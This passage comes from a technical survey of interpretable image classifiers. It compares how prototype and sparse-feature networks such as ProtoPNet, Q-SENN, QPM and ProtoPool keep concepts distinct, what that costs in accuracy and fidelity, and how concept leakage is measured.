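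*Diversity* is 1 − (Redundancy + Imbalance)/2. Redundancy measures the pixel overlap between prototypes assigned to the same part, averaged over the parts. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient of the number of prototypes per part, which is 0 if every part has the same number and approaches 1 if one part has them all.

They report these results on CUB:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Coverage | Diversity |
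|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1 | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare (merges similar prototypes) | 74.4 | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet (traces prototypes to pixels) | 76.7 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6 | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with the foreground term | 81.7 | 0.596 | 0.427 |

DAPL is more accurate than the older networks and scores well on both measures. Its Diversity is 0.275 higher than ProtoPNet's, but more than half of that gain came from the foreground term, which never compares one prototype with another. Attention heads and the contrastive term together account for the remaining 0.125. Lin and Wright also varied the weight of the contrastive term, but they report only the effects on accuracy and Coverage, so it is unclear how much the term contributed to Diversity.

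PixPNet has the highest Diversity and the lowest Coverage, which is possible because Diversity ignores prototypes that are not on any part. Suppose a bird has 15 annotated parts and a species has ten prototypes, each assigned to at most one part:

| Ten prototypes | Redundancy | Imbalance | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each on a different part | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Three on different parts, seven on the background | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
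| Two on each of five parts, with half their pixels in common | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The second set scores slightly higher on Diversity than the third, although seven of the second set's prototypes show no part of the bird. Something similar seems to have happened on FaceForensics++, where ProtoPNet had a Diversity of 0.312 even though most of its displayed prototypes were on the background. One version of DAPL had more than twice ProtoPNet's Coverage, 0.654 against 0.288, but a lower Diversity of 0.294. Diversity and Coverage therefore need to be read together.

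Lin and Wright give two Diversity scores for DAPL with the foreground term on the same faces, 0.318 in their results table and 0.442 in the text. A score of 0.318 would be practically the same as ProtoPNet's, while 0.442 would be a clear improvement.

### Two concepts in one place

Comparing where features respond is a poor test of overlap when two different concepts belong to the same part, such as a wing's colour and its shape. If one feature responds to the colour and another to the shape, each with shares of (0.1, 0.9) over head and wing, the Feature Diversity Loss is −1.0, the same as for two copies of one feature. Training can then lower this loss by moving one of them to a part where it is less useful, or by merging the two and using the freed feature elsewhere.

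The merged concept is hard to interpret. If a network highlights a wing, the reader can't tell whether it used the wing's colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) reduces this ambiguity by showing many patches for one concept. In one case, a single patch left it unclear whether a ProtoPNet prototype represented the background or a barely visible yellow crown. Showing several patches with yellow crowns made it clear that the prototype represented the crown. More examples help a reader name a concept, but they don't help the reader distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the patches.

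*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture by giving two networks different information. One network receives the photograph in greyscale, so it can use shape and texture. The other receives the photograph reduced to 28 × 28 pixels and processes each pixel on its own, so it can use colour but not shape. For each part of each species, both networks produce a map of how well each location in the image matches, and LucidPPN multiplies the two maps. If a head matches at 0.9 in shape and texture but only 0.2 in colour, the combined match is 0.18, and the reader can see that the mismatch is in colour.

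LucidPPN still separates parts by location. During training, it aligns each prototype with a region such as the head or the belly, which another network finds without part annotations. Within a region, it separates concepts by the kind of information they use. This second separation is imperfect because a greyscale photograph still shows whether a wing is dark or light. But in a user study, people identified the correct answer more often with LucidPPN's explanations than with PIP-Net's.

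The opposite problem arises when one concept occurs in several places. Suppose a bird has a hooked beak and is red all over. If a beak feature has shares of (0.9, 0.1) across the head and belly, and a red plumage feature has shares of (0.5, 0.5), the loss is −1.4. If the plumage feature responded mainly to the belly, with shares of (0.1, 0.9), the loss would be −1.8. The loss therefore favours "red belly" over "red", even if a person would use the concept "red". ConRAT is stricter. It allows each concept only one unbroken span, so it can't select both sentences of a review that discusses taste at the beginning and again at the end.

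A feature that responds in one place on each photograph may also mean different things on different photographs. Norrenbrock and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect aircraft with four engines, but note that it might also respond to propellers. *QPM* describes a feature that clearly detects the red eye of the bronzed cowbird when the bird is compared with similar species. Across all species, it is much less closely related to red eyes because it also responds to other things on birds that look different.

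### Separate places with shared evidence

Even if two concepts respond in separate places, the network may have taken its evidence from elsewhere. For example, Saralajew and colleagues' models used a bird's head to predict the colour of its tail. The problem can be worse in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use self-attention to mix information between them, so after a few layers the vector at the wing also contains information about the head.

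In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much this matters. They had several transformer classifiers that explain their predictions by parts or prototypes process every explained region without the rest of the image. Accuracy on CUB fell by 33 points for two of the networks, by 40 for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, and by 82 for ProtoViT. Some of this drop may have occurred because the networks had not been trained on isolated regions, but retraining their last layers on such regions recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

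In a second test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the image's average colour and measured how much evidence the network still credited to it. The existing networks still credited the part with 75% to 95% of the original evidence. An explanation could therefore list a head, a wing and a tail in three separate places, even though most of the evidence for each came from elsewhere in the image. The test is also relevant to DAPL, which they did not test, because its attention heads mix information across the whole photograph before the network compares it with the prototypes.

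Their own network, IsoPartFormer, computes the evidence for each part from that part's pixels alone. When they painted over a part, only 3% of its evidence remained. Its explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part much better than those of the other networks, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with at most 0.34. Its average accuracy over 11 datasets was higher than that of the existing part-based networks, though its main version uses a larger underlying transformer.

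Some evidence depends on two parts together, such as a wing that is much darker than the head. IsoPartFormer captures this with a term for each pair of parts. With six parts there are 15 pairs, so an explanation can have 21 terms instead of six. The terms for single parts don't overlap, but the pair terms bring back some overlap, because each part's pixels contribute to five of them as well as to the part's own term.

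## Using few concepts per decision

Under the diversity principle, concepts should be few as well as distinct. The SLDD-Model has only about five features per species, but two of them can still be copies of each other. Several of its successors suggest that how a network links features to classes affects how distinct the features become.

### Links without degrees

In the SLDD-Model, the link between a feature and a species is a weight that can take any value. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, allow only three values. A feature can count for a species (+1), count against it (−1), or play no part (0). They build the network as follows:

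1. Train an ordinary network with the Feature Diversity Loss and select 50 of its 2,048 features.
2. Fit a sparse linear layer to these features and keep only the largest weights, positive or negative. The number kept is five times the number of classes, so 1,000 for the 200 species in CUB.
3. Replace every remaining weight with α or −α, where α is their average size. For example, 0.9, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.6, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. This is the *quantisation* in the network's name, "quantized self-explaining neural network".
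4. Fix these links and fine-tune the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for four rounds in total.

With 1,000 links and 50 features, each feature links to an average of 20 species. But if links can differ in strength, a shared feature can turn into a detector for one species. Suppose the feature "red plumage" has a weight of 1 for the cardinal and 0.2 for the summer tanager. Each extra unit of activation then raises the cardinal's score by 0.8 more than the tanager's. Training can separate the two species by making this feature respond more strongly to anything typical of cardinals, such as the crest or the black face.

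If both weights are 1, extra activation raises both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. The network then needs another feature to tell the two birds apart, and "red plumage" only has to detect whether the bird is red. This should also help keep features distinct, because five cardinal detectors could all respond to the same crest.

Equal weights also remove most of the ambiguity that duplicate concepts cause. Two copies of a concept can no longer have weights of 5 and −3, although one copy could still count for a species and the other against it.

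Norrenbrock and colleagues compared Q-SENN with a dense network and with their own runs of the SLDD-Model. All three use ResNet-50, and the figures are percentages. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, ImageNet | Diversity@5, CUB | Diversity@5, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.7 | 76.1 | 51.6 | 52.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7 | 72.7 | 67.2 | 58.8 |
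| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 77.2 |

Q-SENN's features respond in more separate places than the SLDD-Model's, and its accuracy is slightly higher on CUB and 1.6 points higher on ImageNet. Larger activations may account for part of its higher diversity@5. On SID@5, the scale-invariant version of that metric, *QPM* reports a difference of only 5 points on CUB, but still 17 on ImageNet.

### Separating quantisation from iteration

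Q-SENN differs from the SLDD-Model in two main ways, the quantised links and the repeated rounds. Norrenbrock and colleagues removed each in turn. Together with the SLDD-Model, which has neither, this gives all four combinations:

| Version | Accuracy, CUB (%) | Diversity@5, CUB (%) | Dependence, CUB (%) | Alignment, CUB | Accuracy, TravelingBirds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (SLDD-Model) | 85.7 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 1.9 | 64.1 |
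| Iteration only | 85.4 | 64.4 | 46.8 | 3.1 | 70.0 |
| Quantisation only | 85.9 | 70.9 | 29.2 | 1.7 | 63.9 |
| Both (Q-SENN) | 85.9 | 78.1 | 30.0 | 2.2 | 67.3 |

*Dependence* is the average share of the evidence that comes from the most important feature. It would be 20% if five features always contributed equally. Quantisation lowers it from about 47% to about 30%, with or without iteration, so the other features contribute a larger share.

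Quantisation and iteration together raise diversity@5 by 10.9 points, while quantisation alone raises it by 3.7 and iteration alone lowers it by 2.8. Iteration therefore separates the features only when the links are quantised. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested three strengths of link instead of one. Diversity@5 fell back to roughly the SLDD-Model's level, and accuracy did not generally improve. This supports their explanation that features become more distinct when all links have the same strength.

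Iteration mainly helps on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with new backgrounds. Each species always appears against the same type of scene in the training photographs, but against random scenes in the test photographs. The dense network's accuracy is only 39.4% because it relies heavily on the background. Fine-tuning with few features makes each feature more general. A link that depends on the background then becomes less useful, and the next round can drop it.

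*Alignment* measures how much a feature's activation rises, relative to its average, when the bird has the annotated attribute that fits the feature best. Quantisation lowers this score from 3.1 to 2.2 in the iterated versions, so the version with the most widely separated features does not have the features that best match the annotated attributes.

### Choosing features and links together

Q-SENN selects its features first and then fits the links. *QPM* (short for "Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model") chooses both at once by solving a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem whose objective can contain products of two variables. Let s_d be 1 if the network keeps feature d and 0 if not, and let w_cd be 1 if class c uses feature d and 0 if not. The programme maximises

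Σ a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ r_de s_d s_e + Σ b_d s_d,

where the first sum runs over all classes c and features d, the second over all pairs of features d and e, and the third over all features.

- a_cd is the correlation, over the training photographs, between the activation of feature d and whether the photograph shows class c.
- r_de is the similarity of two features. Each feature has a list of correlations, one for each class, and r_de is the cosine between the two lists. Negative and low values count as zero.
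- b_d is a bonus for features that respond in a small area.

The solution must also meet three constraints:

- The network keeps exactly 50 features: Σ s_d = 50.
- Every class uses exactly five of them: Σ w_cd s_d = 5, summed over d.
- No two classes use the same five.

The last constraint leaves many options, because there are more than two million ways to choose five features from 50. Links can only be 0 or 1, so no feature counts against a class and two copies of a feature can't cancel. But a duplicate would still count twice, which is why the similarity penalty matters.

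Suppose, for example, that the network must keep two of three features and assign one to the cardinal and the other to the summer tanager. Both birds are red, but only the cardinal has a black face. "Red belly" has a correlation of 0.60 with each bird, "red wing" has 0.55 with each, and "black face" has 0.50 with the cardinal and 0 with the tanager. The formula counts each pair of features twice, and the example leaves out the bonus and the cut-off for low similarities.

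| Features kept | Best total correlation | Similarity penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly, red wing | 1.15 | 2.00 | −0.85 |
| Red belly, black face | 1.10 | 1.41 | −0.31 |
| Red wing, black face | 1.05 | 1.41 | −0.36 |

Selecting by correlation alone would give each species one of the two red features, although neither feature distinguishes the species. With the penalty, the programme keeps "red belly" for the tanager and "black face" for the cardinal.

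The penalty depends on which classes two features are associated with, not on where in the image they respond. Hooked beaks and large talons are associated with the same birds of prey, so the programme treats them as near-duplicates. Two features that both respond to wings, but on different species, incur little or no penalty.

An ablation on CUB in *QPM* supports this. With neither the penalty nor the bonus, a feature's activations had an average cosine similarity of 33.9% with those of its most similar feature. Adding the penalty reduced this to 22.7% and raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.0%. Although the features became less similar statistically, they were no further apart on the bird, as SID@5 fell slightly from 89.0% to 88.5%.

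The solution is close to globally optimal, although the paper describes it as globally optimal. With 2,048 features and 200 species, there are 411,648 yes-or-no variables, and enforcing every constraint from the start is too slow. The published method instead solves a relaxed problem and adds constraints when the solution violates them, which usually takes less than four hours on CUB. A three-day search improved the objective by only 0.5%, and the resulting network was 0.1 points less accurate. Accuracy can fall when the objective improves because the objective relies on measurements from before fine-tuning, and the features change afterwards.

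### Results with five features per class

The comparison in *QPM* uses smaller images than the one in *Q-SENN* and crops the CUB images to the bird, so its accuracies differ slightly from those above. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, ImageNet | SID@5, CUB | SID@5, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.6 | 76.1 | 57.7 | 37.1 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 72.7 | 88.2 | 64.7 |
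| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 74.3 | 93.3 | 82.0 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 74.2 | 90.1 | 64.1 |

QPM is slightly more accurate than Q-SENN on CUB and about equally accurate on ImageNet, but its features are less well separated in the image, especially on ImageNet. Its accuracy advantage grows when there are fewer features, reaching 1.5 points with only 20 features for all 200 species, presumably because each redundant feature then takes up a larger share of the total.

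Giving every class exactly five features also helps. Accuracy on CUB fell from 85.1% to 84.3% when the programme only had to average five per class. If a species has only one or two features, those features tend to respond to the whole bird, which makes them less useful for the other species that share them. Q-SENN has this weakness because its number of features per class varies widely.

Related species also tend to share features in QPM. For the 25 pairs of species with the most similar annotated attributes, the similarity between the two species' sets of features in QPM was 47.9% of the similarity between their attributes, compared with 29.2% in the SLDD-Model and 23.4% in Q-SENN. A reader can therefore often compare two similar species by looking at the few features they don't share. For example, one QPM represents the Rottweiler and the Doberman with the same features except for the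 head. As this would suggest, it mistakes a Doberman for a Rottweiler when the head is hidden.

Having few features in total also has a drawback. On ImageNet, 1,000 classes draw five features each from a pool of only 50, so each feature applies to 100 classes on average. It is hard to think of 50 visible properties that each apply to about 100 kinds of object and together distinguish all 1,000. *QPM* acknowledges that its features often respond to several unrelated things, as the "red eye" feature did for classes other than cowbirds. Its successor, *MonoQPM*, tries to split such features into separate concepts.

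### Making similar classes differ in one feature

Pairs of classes that differ in a single feature make QPM easy to read, but they are rare. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser et al., 2025) adds a constraint that produces more of them. It first selects the pairs of classes whose correlations with the features are most alike, 100 pairs for the 200 species in CUB, and requires the two classes in each pair to share four of their five features. It then relaxes the constraint so that at least as many pairs must share four features, but the network can choose different pairs. For instance, the bronzed and shiny cowbirds differ only in the feature for a red eye.

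The constraint makes the explanations of different species overlap more. This overlap is useful because the shared features show what two birds have in common and the remaining feature shows how they differ. Five copies of one feature within a single explanation would not be useful in this way.

However, the constraint makes the distinguishing feature more likely to become a class detector. Raising a shared feature doesn't help the network tell the two cowbirds apart, so the classification loss pushes almost entirely on the feature they don't share. In an example with typical activations, that push was about 4,000 times as strong as the push on the shared features. The "red eye" feature could therefore start responding to anything that sets a bronzed cowbird apart.

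Norrenbrock and colleagues counter this with the *Feature Grounding Loss*:

L = −(average activation of the class's features − average activation of all other features) / highest activation.

If all five features of the correct class have an activation of 1 and all other features are 0, the loss is −1. If one of the five is 1 and the other four are 0.2, the loss is −0.36. Training therefore strengthens all five features instead of relying on one. The loss doesn't compare the five features, so it would also be −1 if they were copies of one another.

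With this loss, accuracy on CUB stayed at 85.3%, while alignment with annotated attributes rose from 3.0 to 3.8. The share of features active on a test photograph fell from 39.9% to 22.3%, or from about 20 features to 11. CHiQPM reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.1 points above QPM and 0.8 below the dense network.

CHiQPM can also return a set of species when there isn't enough evidence to pick one. It ranks the features of each candidate species from most to least active and groups species that share the strongest ones. In a photograph of a bronzed cowbird whose pale red eye was hard to see, it detected two features typical of black birds but too little evidence to identify the species, so it returned a group of black birds.

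A calibration step on separate photographs sets the size of these groups so that they include the correct species at a chosen rate. The groups are easier to explain than those from a standard method that ignores the features, but they are also larger, especially when the chosen rate is high. At a rate of 90%, they contained 1.73 species on average, compared with 1.32 for the standard method. At 95%, they contained 9.05, compared with 2.41.

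### Sharing prototypes between classes

Prototype networks can also reduce the total number of concepts by letting similar species share prototypes. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) trains a ProtoPNet as usual and then merges similar prototypes from different species. It merges two prototypes by deleting one and letting the species that used it share the other.

They do not measure similarity by distance in latent space, because ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes the prototypes of different species apart even when they look alike. They compare the values that two prototypes give over all training photographs:

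similarity = 1 / Σ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²,

where g(x, p) is the best match for prototype p anywhere in photograph x. Two prototypes that always give nearly the same value therefore count as similar, wherever their vectors lie. Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people pairs of prototypes chosen by this measure and by latent distance, and asked which pair was more consistent. Of 285 answers, 195 favoured the new measure, 61 favoured latent distance, and 29 were undecided.

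The measure ignores where in the photograph each prototype matches, so it could also merge a beak with talons if the two always occur together. But merging worked well in one example, where 18 prototypes from 17 species became a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings. At least one species must have had two of these prototypes, so the merger also removed a duplicate within a class.

Merging many prototypes lowers accuracy. With ResNet-34 on CUB, accuracy was 74.7% after merging reduced 2,000 prototypes to 400, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet that kept 1,655. Starting with many prototypes still helped, since a ProtoPNet trained with only 400 reached 72.6%.

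Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, avoid the separate merging stage. Their network, ProtoPool, fills ten slots for each species from a shared pool of 202 prototypes. Each slot starts with a probability for every prototype in the pool, and training gradually concentrates the probability on one of them. With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy, which is higher than ProtoPNet with about eight times as many prototypes but lower than TesNet, which reached 82.7% with 2,000 prototypes.

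ProtoPool's best single-network result on CUB was 85.5%, but it used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. *QPM* reports that ProtoPool reached 79.4% without that pretraining, compared with 85.1% for QPM with 50 features. The number of concepts can't explain this gap by itself, because ProtoPool also replaces its prototypes with the features of real training patches, a restriction that QPM's features don't have.

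The pool alone doesn't prevent the same prototype from filling several of a species' slots. Rymarczyk and colleagues therefore add up the cosine similarities between the probability lists of a species' slots and penalise the sum. Probabilities can't be negative, so the sum is zero only if no two slots use the same prototype. Without this penalty, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.4% on CUB and from 88.9% to 86.8% on cars. Most diversity penalties affect accuracy less than this one does, probably because a repeated prototype leaves fewer ways to distinguish the species from the others.

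The penalty compares only which prototypes the slots use, not what those prototypes represent. If prototypes 7 and 12 in the pool are copies of each other, a species can use both without penalty. In one of the paper's examples, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes that all relate to yellow feathers.

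## What diversity costs in accuracy and fidelity

Every method for keeping concepts distinct restricts what a network can learn. These restrictions sometimes reduce accuracy and sometimes raise it. Their effect on fidelity depends on the definition of *fidelity*, a word researchers use in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of fidelity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the concepts to preserve the "relevant information" in the input, but don't specify what it should be relevant to. They train the concepts as an autoencoder, which treats fidelity as the ability to reconstruct the input. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock and colleagues measure fidelity as classification accuracy, so the relevant information is whatever is needed to predict the label. Other researchers use "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation matches what the model actually used. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this faithfulness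 and test it separately.

A set of concepts can help to reconstruct an input without helping much to classify it, or the reverse. Concepts that record the colour of every leaf behind a bird help to reconstruct the photograph but do little to identify the species. A single concept that outputs the species number is enough to predict the label but not to reconstruct the photograph.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) measures information about the input separately from information about the label, and compares reconstruction errors on seven datasets. SENN's mean squared error ranged from 0.05 on CUB to 1.10 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The paper's own network, LCBM, had a lower error on six datasets and the same error on CUB. This doesn't show that LCBM's concepts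 are better, because LCBM represents each concept by a whole vector, which gives its decoder more information than SENN's single number per concept.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the predicted label stays the same either. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) studied methods that explain a trained network by breaking its internal vectors into a few concepts. They chose images that the network classified with 100% accuracy, rebuilt the internal vectors from the concepts, and ran the rebuilt vectors through the rest of the network. With an existing method called CRAFT, accuracy on the class "train" fell to 40%.

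This can happen because the classifier may depend heavily on a direction in which the vectors hardly vary. Suppose one coordinate records the thin ring around a bird's eye, and the log-odds of one species over another are 20 times that coordinate. When the coordinate is 0.05, the log-odds are 1 and the first species has a probability of 73%. If the reconstruction changes the coordinate to −0.05, the squared error rises by only 0.01, but the probability falls to 27%.

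Bhusal and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after reconstruction. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities is at most √(2·KL). A divergence of 0.02 limits the sum to 0.2 and the change in any single probability to 0.1. With this penalty, accuracy on the reconstructed vectors stayed at 100%.

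### When a second concept helps

Mutual information shows when keeping concepts apart should help a classifier. For two concepts h₁ and h₂ and a label y,

I(h₁, h₂; y) = I(h₁; y) + I(h₂; y | h₁).

The last term is the information that h₂ adds when h₁ is already known. It is zero if h₂ is an exact copy of h₁.

Suppose a network is limited to two concepts and must distinguish two equally common species. Its first concept is a head detector that picks the right species in 80% of photographs, which provides 0.28 bits of information about the label. The table compares three choices for the second concept. In the last two rows, the second detector's errors are independent of the head detector's.

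| Second concept | Information it adds (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the head detector | 0 | 0.28 |
| Another head detector, right 80% of the time | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing detector, right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Replacing the exact copy with the wing detector helps slightly. Replacing the second head detector with the wing detector loses 0.16 bits, because the best evidence for these species is on the head. A penalty that compares only locations penalizes the first two rows equally, so it can help in one case and hurt in the other.

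A copy does the most harm when a network has few concepts, because it takes up room that another concept could use.

Statistical overlap can be useful too. One can rewrite the information that the second concept adds as

I(h₂; y | h₁) = I(h₂; y) − I(h₁; h₂) + I(h₁; h₂ | y).

An independence penalty reduces I(h₁; h₂), the overlap between the concepts. But the last term, the overlap that remains once the label is known, can equal or outweigh this reduction.

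For example, suppose a species is either red or grey, the light is either warm or neutral, and all four combinations are equally common. Let h₁ be how red the bird looks, with one point for red plumage and one for warm light. A value of 1 is ambiguous and occurs half the time, so h₁ gives 0.5 bits of information about the species. Let h₂ be whether the light is warm. Alone, h₂ gives no information about the species, and it shares 0.5 bits of information with h₁. But together the two concepts always identify the species, because the network can subtract the effect of the light from the apparent redness. An independence penalty discourages this useful pair, much as it did the natural pair of beak and talons.

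These calculations describe the best possible classifier, but a self-explaining network usually just adds up its concepts' contributions and learns from a limited number of photographs. A diversity penalty can therefore also improve test accuracy, by making the available information easier to use or by reducing overfitting.

### What happens when researchers switch diversity on

Several researchers have trained the same network with and without a diversity mechanism. These are their accuracies:

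| Mechanism and data | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Diversity Loss, 2,048 features per species (CUB) | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Feature Diversity Loss, about five features per species (CUB) | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| Links of equal strength, from Q-SENN (CUB) | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| Hard orthonormality, AMP (CUB) | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| Hard orthonormality, AMP (cars) | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Orthonormality penalty, ProtoVAE (MNIST) | 99.2 | 99.4 |
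| Orthogonality penalty, Deformable ProtoPNet without its margin (CUB) | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Penalty on shared words, ConRAT (beer reviews) | 91.1 | 89.6 |

In the two results for the Feature Diversity Loss, the loss helped only when each species had few features, which fits the argument about room. ConRAT's result fits the opposite case, where the best evidence may be in one place, the reviewer's overall verdict.

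AMP's gain on CUB is harder to explain. AMP starts with ten directions per species, so a few duplicates should do less harm than in a network with five features. But most CUB photographs activate only three of the ten, so duplicates may do more harm than the starting number suggests. Jia and colleagues conclude that enforcing geometric diversity avoids a loss of accuracy. That is true of their own network, but Deformable ProtoPNet lost almost a point of accuracy with a softer version of the constraint.

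Coverage also depends on how strongly the model is pushed towards diversity. Lin and Wright varied the weight of the contrastive term that separates the prototypes in DAPL. Coverage of the bird's parts was 0.523 at a weight of 0.01 and peaked at 0.600 at a weight of 0.5. At weights of 1 and above, it fell to between 0.434 and 0.579. Lin and Wright suggest that too strong a term forces the prototypes into distinctions that don't match natural visual patterns.

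They also varied the size of the vectors that each attention head produces. Reducing it from 32 numbers to 16 raised both Diversity, from 0.221 to 0.277, and accuracy, from 81.0% to 81.6%. Reducing it to 8 raised Diversity again, to 0.302, but accuracy fell to 80.2%. Smaller vectors also hold less information, so the extra diversity may not have caused the drop.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes for particular groups, as PanVAE's results on faces showed.

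### Why accuracies from different papers don't form a ranking

Published accuracies are an unreliable basis for ranking these methods, because the same baseline can score very differently in different papers. For ProtoPNet with DenseNet-161 as the underlying network, Jia and colleagues report 83.3% accuracy on CUB, while Lin and Wright report 76.13%. Both papers, from 2026, use ten prototypes per species.

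Jia and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird and enlarge it to 448 × 448 pixels. Cropping and high resolution should both help with small markings. Lin and Wright give neither an image size nor a cropping procedure, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

The gap is large enough to reverse a comparison. With DenseNet-161, AMP reaches 87.8% accuracy and DAPL 81.7%, a difference of 6.1 points. But when each is compared with the ProtoPNet result in its own paper, DAPL improves by 5.6 points and AMP by 4.5. This doesn't show that DAPL is better, since gains usually become harder as accuracy rises. Finding out which is better would require training both networks on the same images.

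ProtoPNet's reported accuracy on MNIST also differs between papers, at 94.7% in *ProtoVAE* and 98.8% in *Pantypes*. *ProtoVAE* adapted ProtoPNet's public code to its own small encoder, with five prototypes per digit and 31 epochs of training. *Pantypes* leaves the training details to its published code, so the paper doesn't explain the higher figure. ProtoVAE's advantage over ProtoPNet is 4.7 points in the first paper and 0.5 points in the second.

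This also weakens Gautam and colleagues' explanation that ProtoPNet has low accuracy because it relies on real training images, few of which represent a class well. If that were the main reason for its low accuracy on MNIST, ProtoPNet should not have reached 98.8%. However, both papers report 58.7% on QuickDraw with a standard deviation of 0.0, so Kjærsgaard and colleagues may have reused the earlier result.

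The choice of encoder alone can change accuracy by several percentage points. Gautam and colleagues list SENN at 79.3% on QuickDraw with their small encoder and at 85.5% with a larger one from another paper. But when they gave ProtoVAE a larger encoder, a pretrained ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.6% to 80.5%. Readers therefore can't correct for differences in encoder with a fixed adjustment.

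Measures of explanation quality have the same problem. Jia and colleagues report that 56.0% of ProtoPNet's prototypes consistently match the same part of the bird, but Huang and colleagues found at most 31.6% with the same measure.

### How leakage restores accuracy

A network with few concepts can also stay accurate if the concept values contain more information than their names suggest. Cardinals and summer tanagers both have red bellies, so a correct yes-or-no label for "red belly" can't separate them. But if the network gives this concept a value of 0.93 for every cardinal and 0.97 for every tanager, a classifier can tell the birds apart perfectly, while a reader sees only that both have very red bellies.

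This is *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* distinguishes the kind that passes between concepts from *task leakage*, in which a concept's representation Ĉᵢ contains more information about the class Y than the true concept Cᵢ does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

If the two birds are equally common, the true label in the example gives 0 bits of information about which one is in the photograph, and the network's value gives 1 bit.

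Researchers first studied leakage in concept bottleneck models, where people have labelled the concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe two studies from 2021. Mahinpei and colleagues found that training the concepts and the task together caused leakage even when they decorrelated the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced each concept and found that they included background as well as the place where the concept should be. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed impurity measures, which compare how well one concept's representation predicts the other concepts with how well its true labels predict them.

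Two concepts can be uncorrelated and still both contain information that their names don't mention, so making concepts diverse doesn't ensure that they mean what they seem to.

Restricting concepts to yes or no limits leakage because each value can then carry at most one bit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to create the bottleneck that ordinary concept values do not provide. Sinha and Zhang write that yes-or-no concepts leak more than continuous ones, but they seem to have swapped the two.

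Representing a concept by a vector has the opposite effect and, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tends to amplify leakage. De Santis and colleagues still chose vectors for LCBM because they found that networks with one number per concept lose accuracy when there are few concepts. On Tiny ImageNet, with 30 concepts for 200 classes, LCBM outperformed the weakest concept-based network by up to 50%.

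In principle, eight yes-or-no concepts are enough to give each of 200 classes its own code, but it is hard to find concepts that a network can detect, that a person can recognise and that work in a simple sum. LCBM makes this easier by computing each concept's weight from its vector. De Santis and colleagues point out that the vector for "vehicle" may also describe the vehicle's colour and size, which they regard as a richer representation. The weight listed for "vehicle" in the explanation may then depend on the colour. Whether to call this leakage depends on what "vehicle" was supposed to include, which a label does not specify.

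### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains two simple classifiers to predict the class, one from the true concept labels and one from the network's concept values. If the second is more accurate, the concept values must contain information that the labels don't. The test can miss leakage when the network predicts the concepts badly, since those errors may lower the second classifier's accuracy as much as the leaked information raises it.

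In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the extra information directly. They tested their measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depends on the classifier they use for the estimate.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a shuffling test that randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training images, so that each image receives another image's whole set, and then retrains the network. The shuffled labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but contain no information about the image or its class. If the retrained network still classifies well, it must be getting its information some other way.

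The paper's own model, which represents dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one. So a model can avoid leakage even when its concepts depend on each other. By contrast, a label-free model, which gets its concepts from other AI models instead of human annotators, leaked strongly through its continuous concept values.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures of leakage for four kinds of model, each trained once. Concept–task leakage is the extra information a concept's value gives about the class, and interconcept leakage is the extra information two concepts give about each other.

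| Model | Concept–task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
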